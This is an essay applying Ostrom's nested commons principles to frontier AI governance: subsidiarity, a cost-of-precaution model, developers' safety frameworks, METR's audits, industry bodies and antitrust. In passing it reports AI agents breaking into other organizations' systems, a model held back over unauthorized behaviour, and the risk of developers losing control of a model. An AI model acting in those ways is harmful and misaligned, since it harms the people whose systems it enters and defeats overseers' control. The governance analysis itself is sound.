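Connecting many kinds of institution is a looser requirement than nesting, and it comes closer to polycentric governance in general.

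Independent monitoring seems the most useful of these principles for AI. Stern observed that the heaviest users of a global resource are in the best position to monitor its use but have an incentive to underreport it. The same is true of AI developers, who know most about their own models and have commercial reasons to play down the dangers. Participation by affected parties would also help by bringing in people who stand to lose from a risky release. But it is hard to arrange when the affected parties are the world's population, and Stern acknowledged that even experts struggle to understand such complex systems. Planning to adapt works only when a mistake leaves time to adapt.

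### Do lessons from small groups carry over?

McGinnis and Ostrom (1996) argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that research on small commons is relevant to cooperation between countries. They wrote that many local and global problems are similar in substance and that the logic of the situation is fundamentally the same despite the vast difference in scale, so similar principles should help people cooperate. They added that a global system is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

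The geographer David Harvey was more sceptical in *Rebel Cities* (2012). He argued that a hundred farmers may be able to share the water of a small river basin, but their solution can't carry over to global warming, because the nature of the problem changes with its scale. He also argued that nested organization is in some sense hierarchical and that Ostrom avoided calling it that. He thought large problems might require hierarchy and that many on the political left were unwilling to admit this.

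The claim of a shared logic fits relations between AI developers well. Each company might prefer that they all slow down but fear being the only one to do it. Irrigators have the same worry, and monitoring and trust could help in both cases.

The analogy with small commons works badly for relations between developers and everyone else. An irrigator who takes too much harms a group he belongs to, and his neighbours can fine him. A company that takes too much risk mostly endangers people who have no part in its decisions and no way to punish it. Ostrom excluded cases with large spillovers of this kind from her original analysis, so her findings can't show that the same principles would handle them. Harvey is right that the problem changes, but with AI it changes because the harm falls outside the group, not because the group has grown.

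Some evidence suggests that larger and more distant organizations have more trouble achieving cooperation. Stern recalls American studies in which energy-saving programmes run by community groups or city-owned utilities did better than similar ones run by larger, more remote bodies. This supports Harvey's doubts about scaling up, but also McGinnis and Ostrom's point about protecting local cooperation.

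Dietz and colleagues compared two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers had a strong influence on the state's rules and largely obeyed them. In the inshore fishery for cod and similar fish, the rules came from above and were based on models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. An international AI body that ignored what developers' own safety staff knew could meet similar resistance.

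Harvey's charge that nesting hides a hierarchy doesn't fit the federation at Bacarra-Vintar, which the zanjeras' own leaders ran, but it does fit the kind of governance AI may need. Stern suggests restricting local autonomy, which requires a layer with the power to restrict it. If an international body could forbid a company to release a dangerous model, the system would be a hierarchy on that question, whatever autonomy the company kept elsewhere. Calling the system "nested" without mentioning that power would omit the part governments would find hardest to accept.

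### Shared AI resources and shared AI risk

Some proposals for nested AI governance concern a different problem from global AI risk. Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's eight principles to the resources people need to build and study AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including evaluation methods) and energy. His examples include data cooperatives modelled on credit unions and BigScience, a collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce openly licensed language models. He sees nesting as the principle that could turn a local AI commons into a larger ecosystem. He also equates nesting with polycentricity, which is a broader idea.

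These resources resemble Ostrom's canals more than catastrophic risk does. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but someone still has to store, document and maintain it, and users can free-ride on that work. Computing power is scarcer, because two groups can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

Shared digital resources avoid some of the difficulties of other global commons. The P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* reproduces an analysis by David Rozas and colleagues (2021), who applied Stern's comparison to large online communities such as Wikipedia and the Firefox web browser. They set aside his concern about degradation, since using an online encyclopedia doesn't wear it out, and his doubts about learning, since these communities have developed ways to learn from experience and spread good practice. They kept his concerns about conflicting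 interests and cultural diversity.

A data cooperative could therefore be a reasonable place to try nesting. If nesting failed there, most of the harm would probably fall on the members, who could change the rules or leave. Success there would be weak evidence that nesting could manage catastrophic AI risk, where a failure could harm outsiders and the damage might be permanent.

Managing the resources well can even conflict with reducing the risk. Publishing a model's weights shares a valuable resource, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Computing power presents the same conflict. Garrido-Merchán counts its shortage among the constraints on an AI commons, but that shortage is also one reason only about a dozen companies can build frontier models. A nested system that gave many more groups enough computing power to train such models would succeed at sharing,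 but it would weaken the condition on which frontier AI most resembles a village, its small number of developers.

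## Which layer should decide what

A company, its government and an international body could each claim the right to decide who may train a frontier model. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a task belongs to the lowest layer that can do it satisfactorily.

Subsidiarity began as a moral principle. Marshall traces it to the belief that every person has an inherent dignity, so larger organizations exist to serve individuals and should not take on any task that a group closer to those individuals could do just as well. The European Union later adopted it as a constitutional principle. Cole (2015) writes in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* that it was also the basis of the Ostroms' approach to polycentric governance. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found some support for this approach when they compared police departments in Indianapolis and other cities, where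 large, consolidated departments often did worse than small ones.

But subsidiarity is vague. Marshall quotes Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, as saying that its chief advantage seemed to be "its capacity to mean all things to all interested parties". Anyone who uses it first has to decide what makes a layer "able" to do a task.

### McKean's rule and Marshall's amendment

Marshall discusses a test proposed by Margaret McKean, a political scientist known for her work on Japanese village commons. A unit decides alone on anything that affects nobody outside it. If an action would affect another unit, the decision moves up one layer at a time until it reaches a layer where everyone with a real interest has a voice. Under this rule a zanjera at Bacarra-Vintar could maintain its own small canals as it liked, but it would need its neighbours' agreement before closing their gates to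 send more water downstream.

Marshall adds that even without spillovers, there is reason to move a task up if a unit lacks the money, skills or authority to do it well. A farmers' group can't give itself legal recognition, for example. He would let such a task move up only as far as necessary to meet the required standard.

Higher layers should also check whether the lower unit could learn to do the job. Marshall cites Sri Lanka's Gal Oya district, where a project began in 1979 to revive the country's largest and reputedly most run-down irrigation system. Farmers started with small tasks and took on larger ones as their confidence grew. AI regulators could build their skills similarly by testing weak models, but nobody can safely practise on a release that might cause a catastrophe.

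Subsidiarity protects self-government for its own sake as well as for its results. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) takes this distinction from the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal. On this view, communities have a claim to govern themselves in matters that primarily affect them, even when a higher layer would be more efficient. A company has little such claim to decide alone whether to release a dangerous model, because most of the people at risk are outsiders. Countries have a stronger claim to govern themselves, which is one reason many would resist an international veto.

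### Applying the rule to five AI tasks

The table applies McKean's test of spillovers and Marshall's test of capacity to five tasks.

| Task | How a failure could spread | Layer under McKean's rule | Who has most of the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing safety tests | A weak test lets a dangerous model through | International, if the result decides a release | Developers' teams and some government institutes |
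| Securing model weights | Thieves can run the model anywhere | International | Developers |
| Starting a very large training run | The new model escapes control, or rivals speed up | International for the largest runs | Developers |
| Releasing a model | People in any country can misuse it | International | Developers, with some national regulators |
| Reporting an incident | Other countries miss a warning | International for dangers that cross borders | Developers and national authorities |

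Releasing a model is the clearest case of a decision that affects other countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* concerns a law that the British government was developing at the time. The paper argues that even a national law must have an international scope, because AI companies work in many countries and their models cross borders easily.

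Under McKean's rule, the international layer should decide how well a company must guard its model's weights, because thieves who copied them could use the model anywhere. That layer is badly placed to do the guarding itself, which seems like the most local task because it means protecting computers in particular buildings. An international inspector who knew every detail of a company's defences would also be a target for thieves.

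A training run is harder to assign to a layer. A model that stays inside the company and under its control harms nobody, and most training runs are harmless. The largest ones are different because nobody knows beforehand exactly what the finished model will be able to do, and because they may push rivals to start bigger runs.

Tests can stay with a developer's own team if they are used only for research. Once test results determine whether a model goes on sale, everyone the model could harm has an interest in how hard the test is. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, reached a compatible conclusion. They judged nine areas of AI policy by spillovers across borders, differences in countries' capacity to govern, the risk that companies will move to countries with looser rules, and the need for national rules to work together. They found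 strong benefits from international action on testing models and monitoring incidents, among other areas, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, bias and the distribution of chips. Their nine areas don't include securing weights, starting training runs or releasing models.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination. Of the ten cases it was tried on, five called for coordination, two for a warning or other support, and three for no international response.

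Under Gomez and colleagues' scheme, an event goes straight to the international layer, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. They modelled this on the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. They note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred.

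They argue for early reporting because a developer may see that someone has stolen its model without seeing what the thief does with it, while the victims see the harm without knowing its source. This also exposes a weakness in McKean's rule, which works only if somebody can tell that an act will affect another unit. Farmers can see when a closed gate leaves a neighbour dry, but the people best able to judge whether a decision about AI should move to a higher layer usually work for the company that would lose control of it.

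### Why this looks like renaming the problem

All five tasks can fail in ways that affect every country. Under McKean's rule, they therefore belong to the international layer, where authority is weakest, and not to the team, the firm, the industry body or the national regulator. People turn to nesting because no world government exists, yet the rule assigns the most dangerous tasks to the layer where that government is missing. The charge that nesting only renames the global problem is strongest here, because assigning these tasks to the international layer restates the need for global coordination without explaining how to achieve it.

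Small commons rarely faced this difficulty because, according to Ostrom and colleagues, most of the successful ones lay within a single country. The federation at Bacarra-Vintar could also give more water to the zanjeras that did more of the work, but no international body can limit protection from an AI catastrophe to the countries that help prevent it.

Marshall's amendment makes the problem worse. He expected a lack of capacity in lower layers to be a reason to move tasks up, but in AI the lower layers have most of the technical capacity. Only the world as a whole includes everyone a bad release could harm, and it has no organization able to judge or stop the release.

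One way to soften the charge is to set a threshold. The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger, whom Marshall quotes, complained that subsidiarity barely restrains the European Commission because almost any government activity has some effect across borders. A sensible threshold would ignore small or very unlikely effects. But when the possible harm is $100 trillion, even a 1 in 100,000 chance means an expected harm of $1 billion. A threshold would usefully keep routine updates with the developers, but the most dangerous decisions would still go to the top.

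### How much care each layer would choose

A simple model shows why it matters who decides. Suppose that a release has probability *p*₀ of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes precautions, and that the catastrophe would cost the world *H*. The decision-maker bears a share *s* of that harm and ignores the rest. It can spend an amount *c* on precaution, and each additional *k* of spending divides the remaining risk by about 2.7. It chooses *c* to minimize the sum of its spending and its own expected loss:

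*c* + *s* · *p*₀ · exp(−*c*/*k*) · *H*

An extra dollar of precaution is worth spending as long as it lowers the decision-maker's own expected loss by more than a dollar. Spending therefore stops when

(*s* · *p*₀ · *H* / *k*) · exp(−*c*/*k*) = 1

Solving this for *c* gives the amount it spends, *c* = *k* · ln(*s* · *p*₀ · *H* / *k*). The risk it leaves is

*p*₀ · exp(−*c*/*k*) = *k* / (*sH*)

A decision-maker leaves more risk in place when it bears a smaller share of the harm, and one with a tenth of another's share leaves ten times as much risk.

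The numbers below are invented. The harm *H* is $100 trillion, the starting risk *p*₀ is 1%, and *k* is $1 billion, so every $2.3 billion spent on precaution cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level. The firm bears 1% of the harm, as would a company worth $1 trillion that lost all its value.

| Who decides | Share of harm | Spending on precaution | Risk left | Expected harm left to the world |
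|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1% | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| Large country | 25% | $5.5 billion | 0.004% | $4 billion |
| The world | 100% | $6.9 billion | 0.001% | $1 billion |

The firm spends $4.6 billion less than would be best for the world, which adds $99 billion in expected harm. Spending less still serves the firm's own interests, because it would bear only about $1 billion of the extra harm. A firm that bore less than 0.1% of the harm would spend nothing.

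The model also weakens the case for making every decision at the global level. The total cost to the world, including both precaution and expected harm, is about $102 billion if the firm decides, $9.5 billion if the large country decides and $7.9 billion if the world decides. Moving the decision from the firm to the large country therefore achieves about 98% of the possible reduction in cost. But a country that bore only 1% of the harm would choose no better than the firm, so a national layer is a good substitute for a global one only if the country is large.

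### Misjudgment and racing

In the model, a company can lose only money, but in a global catastrophe its leaders could also lose their lives. Leaders who would refuse a 0.1% chance of dying to launch a product should want more precaution than the firm in the model takes. If they still take large risks, spillovers may not be the main reason.

They may misjudge the risk. Stern writes that under uncertainty, people who use a resource may be tempted to act as if the most optimistic projections were correct. A leader might give full weight to the harm to the whole world (*s* = 100%) but believe the starting risk is 0.01% when it is really 1%. She would then spend $2.3 billion and leave a true risk of 0.1%, the same as the well-informed firm that ignored 99% of the harm. An outsider who saw only the spending could not tell which was selfish and which was too optimistic.

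Competition could have a similar effect. Suppose precaution delays a release, so that every dollar spent on it also costs the firm four dollars in business lost to a rival. The firm then spends only $0.7 billion and leaves a risk of 0.5%. Its leaders may fully understand the danger and still fear that a less careful company will take their place.

Spillovers, racing and misjudgment each call for a different remedy. Spillovers are a reason to give the decision to a layer that represents the people at risk. Racing calls for rules that bind all the competitors at once, and a national government can set those rules if all the competitors work in its country. The best remedy for misjudgment is an independent estimate of the risk, but a higher layer that knows less about the model may estimate it worse. It would be safer to let a higher layer add precautions but not cancel those set below it, so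 that one over-optimistic layer can't weaken the precautions set by the others. Nesting therefore helps more against misjudgment and racing than against spillovers alone.

### Splitting each task

Supporters of nesting can answer the charge of renaming by pointing out that part of a task can move to a higher layer while the rest stays below. At Bacarra-Vintar, the federation's board decided when to rebuild the dam, but each team built its own section. AI governance could divide its tasks in much the same way, with higher layers setting standards and lower layers carrying them out.

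*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why such a division might be necessary. Managing a technological risk takes enough knowledge to choose a good response and enough legal, political and managerial power to carry it out. With frontier AI, developers have much of the technical knowledge, but people everywhere have a stake in avoiding a catastrophe. Leaving the whole task to the lower layers would exclude most of the people at risk, while moving it all to the top would waste what the developers know.

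An international agreement could list the dangers that every developer must test for and the results that should stop a release. The developer's own team would write and run the tests. The agreement could specify what kind of attacker a company must be able to keep away from its model weights, and leave the choice of defences to the company. It could also set the size above which a training run needs a national regulator's permission, name a few abilities that no released model may have, and list a few kinds of incident that every country must report to the others at once.

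International documents already lean towards such a division. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of supranational instruments for governing AI, places testing and risk management with individual organizations. It places standards, certification and incident reporting with bodies that oversee a sector or have a government mandate. It places legal rights and broad principles such as "trustworthy AI" at the level of society as a whole. A developer can't work out from principles this general which test result should stop a release.

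Lower layers should be free to decide how to reach a required level of safety but not to set that level, because, as Stern warns, they may use their autonomy to shift harm onto outsiders. A developer that sets its own pass mark for safety can keep the revenue from a risky model and leave most of the danger to outsiders. It has little chance to do this by choosing its own security measures if someone else tries to break in and reports the result.

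That division can be hard to maintain. A team that writes its own test can make the test easy without changing the pass mark, so outsiders would need to check the tests too. Stern points out that independence is difficult when monitors rely on the users of a resource for money or essential information. AI monitors would have this problem because developers control access to their unreleased models.

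People in the lower layers must also be able to measure what a standard covers. Gomez and colleagues criticize the EU's AI Act for counting certain violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, because developers would first have to work out what each violation would look like in their own data. They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Catastrophic risk is even harder to measure, since no test can show that a model has exactly a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe. The standards would have to describe things an inspector can observe, such as a model's performance on a dangerous task, and these are only rough guides to the risk.

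### What the top layer would still have to do

Splitting the tasks leaves the international layer with a smaller job. It would still have to get countries to agree on a minimum standard, check whether they meet it, and respond when one doesn't, but it wouldn't have to run tests, guard computers or review every release.

Some people would spend little effort on that layer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance and design it so that other countries can copy it. It adds that private governance organizations work across borders more easily than governments do. In the invented example, a large country acting alone gets most of the benefit, which lends this view some support. But suppose two large countries host one developer each, and a small country that bears 1% of the harm hosts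 a third. The large countries each leave a risk of 0.004% and the small one leaves 0.1%, about 93% of the total. A private organization could offer the small country a better standard but couldn't make it accept one.

Companies may also move to wherever the rules are loosest. Stern warns of similar "leakage" in environmental policy, where strict rules in one place can shift the damage elsewhere. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* describes international frameworks, national rules and industry standards as three layers that often develop separately, and warns of a race to the bottom unless someone coordinates them. A common minimum standard would remove much of the reason to move if it covered every country able to host a frontier developer.

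The same model shows why countries might want such a minimum and why they might still break it. Suppose that ten countries each host one developer and each bear 1% of the harm from any catastrophe, and the other 90% falls on countries without a developer. Acting alone, each host spends $2.3 billion and leaves a risk of 0.1% from its own developer, so the combined risk is about 1%. If one standard binds all ten, a host that accepts a stricter rule also faces less risk from the other nine developers. Each host would then prefer a standard that costs it $4.6 billion and cuts its own developer's risk to 0.01%. Its total cost, including its share of the expected harm from all ten developers, falls from $12.3 billion to $5.6 billion.

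That is a real gain from cooperation, but 0.01% is still ten times the risk that the world as a whole would choose for each release, because the ten hosts have no reason to count the harm to everyone else. To meet McKean's requirement that everyone affected have a voice, countries without a developer would also need a say in the standard.

Hosts would also be tempted to cheat. If nine kept to the standard and the tenth quietly went back to spending $2.3 billion, the tenth would save about $1.4 billion after counting its share of the extra danger, and would add about $90 billion to the world's expected harm. The others would need a way to detect the cheating before the catastrophe, and a response that cost the cheater more than it saved.

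## Developers' internal teams and industry bodies

In that example, each host country relies on its developer to keep to the standard. Much then depends on whether anyone inside the company can stop a risky training run or release. A safety team that can only advise managers does not count as a nested unit, because it has no power to stop either one.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers what the company's models can do, what could go wrong, and whether the benefits justify the danger. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. NDTV's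 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust stand above the two executives. The Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors. Both bodies normally hear of a decision after the executives have made it. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already create.

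The board approves changes to the policy itself, and must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But when Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

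At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Report, and anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful because they help bad news reach management and people outside the company. But employees have no veto, so a testing team can't stop a release that the chief executive and the scaling officer have approved.

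### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has firmer authority than any safety team. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. OpenAI's managers can't withdraw that power on their own because they would have to answer to state officials. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the review of safety plans to internal councils, which Google created and can reorganize.

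Formal authority can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Earlier that year, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a new "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, the company dissolved it, which a federation of irrigators could not have done to a zanjera.

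Staff concerns can still matter a great deal. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its researchers. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so this is evidence that the company listens to its researchers. But management agreed with them, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had disagreed.

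The safety teams at all three companies are therefore subordinate departments. The most independent bodies, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust, supervise management from above. This may be a good way to run a company, but it differs from the irrigators' systems, which they built from the bottom up.

### A promise that depends on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that under the revised policy, the company would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

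Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Two commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has already contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are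 at least as good as theirs.

The most worrying situation falls between these two. Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one of which is careless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic says it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" it, but it hasn't promised to.

A farmer at Valencia would recognize this reasoning, which isn't cynical. But he could see whether his neighbour's gate was open, whereas Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Unless somebody checks on all the developers, the condition for restraint may never be met, even if every company is willing to meet it.

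Critics think the rewrite has made that harder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and so damaged future trust among developers and between developers and governments. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one benefit of the new system is that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

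The old promise was weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The explanation is reasonable, and the delay probably harmed nobody. But Anthropic set the deadline, missed it, judged the breach and changed the rule, and it would have the same four roles in a serious case.

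### Who says that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic also judges whether its models are "highly capable". Under the policy, they qualify if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also qualify if AI progress has reached double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

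METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's second test, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

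METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as going further and saying that, from her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Two weeks after METR published its review, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Outside scrutiny may have contributed, but the company had already promised its own analysis.

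METR had more access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions.

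McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because a full account of how AI speeds up AI research could increase the danger it describes, whereas a canal guard can announce exactly how a thief opened a gate without much harm. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access to models and data, and Stern warned about this kind of dependence in monitors.

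### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum, a non-profit industry body, publishes technical guidance, funds safety research and brings the companies' experts together. It can set conditions for joining, but it cannot inspect a member's models, fine a member or stop a release. A company that ignored its guidance would therefore lose little beyond goodwill.

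In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, attacks on them, and new abilities that could cause serious harm. Such sharing matches one of the services Ostrom expected from a higher layer, since a company that learns of an attack from a rival does not have to discover it alone. The agreement covered six companies at the time, all American, and left out xAI and every Chinese developer.

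The forum gives AI developers something like the meeting that Valencia's syndics held after their court, but without the court.

Governments had tried to get firmer promises from the industry a year earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Many of them later published frameworks, so the commitments had some effect.

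But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the job of checking them. Anthropic said in 2026 that it cannot commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the industry, which is in tension with the Seoul promise. No industry body had the authority to call the company to account, as the Valencian syndics could with a farmer who broke his canal's rules.

### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

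In September 2026, after AI agents from several developers had broken into other organizations' systems, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it.

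Embedding outside evaluators in every leading developer could fix part of the problem with conditional promises, because each company would have better grounds for believing that its rivals were being careful. METR's study of Anthropic resembles this arrangement but doesn't fulfil the pledge. McCandlish said the study began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

Anthropic did slow down by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months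 apart.

The company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It would now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research the next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and it moved technical staff to security and safety work during the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will always punish caution.

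These steps went beyond what Anthropic's policy required, and the company gave up enough by taking them that they deserve to be taken seriously. But Anthropic alone chose them and can reverse them in January. The September call was for developers to slow down together, which requires an agreement with terms that others can check. In the November essay, Amodei asked governments to supply much of what was missing. He called for mandatory testing by public agencies or third parties they license, and for a block on training or releasing models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

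### Antitrust and the right to organize

Antitrust law limits AI developers' freedom to organize, which is Ostrom's seventh principle. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output, regardless of motive. An agreement among rival developers to hold back their next models could look a lot like a limit on output.

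A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that the society could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

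Developers have more freedom in other respects. Any company may decide alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did. Competitors can do safety research together, and they can usually agree on minimum safety standards if they don't use the standards to shut out rivals. They may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, because American courts protect joint petitions to government from antitrust claims. Two developers may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a six-month pause, even if they could face prosecution for agreeing to one privately.

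*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that developers who exchange safety research directly risk breaching antitrust law, and proposes that a government or private body act as a go-between. A narrow exemption in a 2015 law already lets American companies share technical details of cyber threats without antitrust liability. But Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, which makes it a poor foundation for a lasting institution. Another route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the federal government sponsors and supervises.

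A case from the car industry suggests that governments should be cautious about exempting AI safety agreements from antitrust law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do better. Rivals allowed to make agreements about safety could agree to do less rather than more, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which they had done.

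Ostrom's irrigators needed less supervision because they did outsiders little harm. Her seventh principle, the right to organize, makes sense for AI developers only with conditions. A government could approve each agreement for a fixed period and let independent evaluators examine how it worked. It could also limit the agreement to particular dangers to keep developers from using it to divide up the market. People outside the industry should probably accept the principle only in this qualified form.

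### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared much stricter laws. Their trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside auditors, and the association didn't expel members for poor performance.

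Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for more than 3,000 American chemical plants, adjusted for how toxic each substance was. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because careless companies can join for the reputation and change little.

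Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later made similar comparisons with data from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly drifts to other people. A programme without penalties can help companies avoid harm to themselves, since they already have a reason to act and may only lack the knowledge, but it does much less to prevent harm to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing should therefore work best against attacks that hurt the developers, such as the theft of model weights, and worst against releases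 that are profitable for the developer and dangerous for everyone else.

The American nuclear industry did better. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

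INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other operators, to inspect each plant every year or two, and it grades the plants. In the period Rees describes, its president showed the results to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting, so they could all see who had done badly. The reports stay confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank. The industry's insurance company required INPO membership and took the ratings into account.

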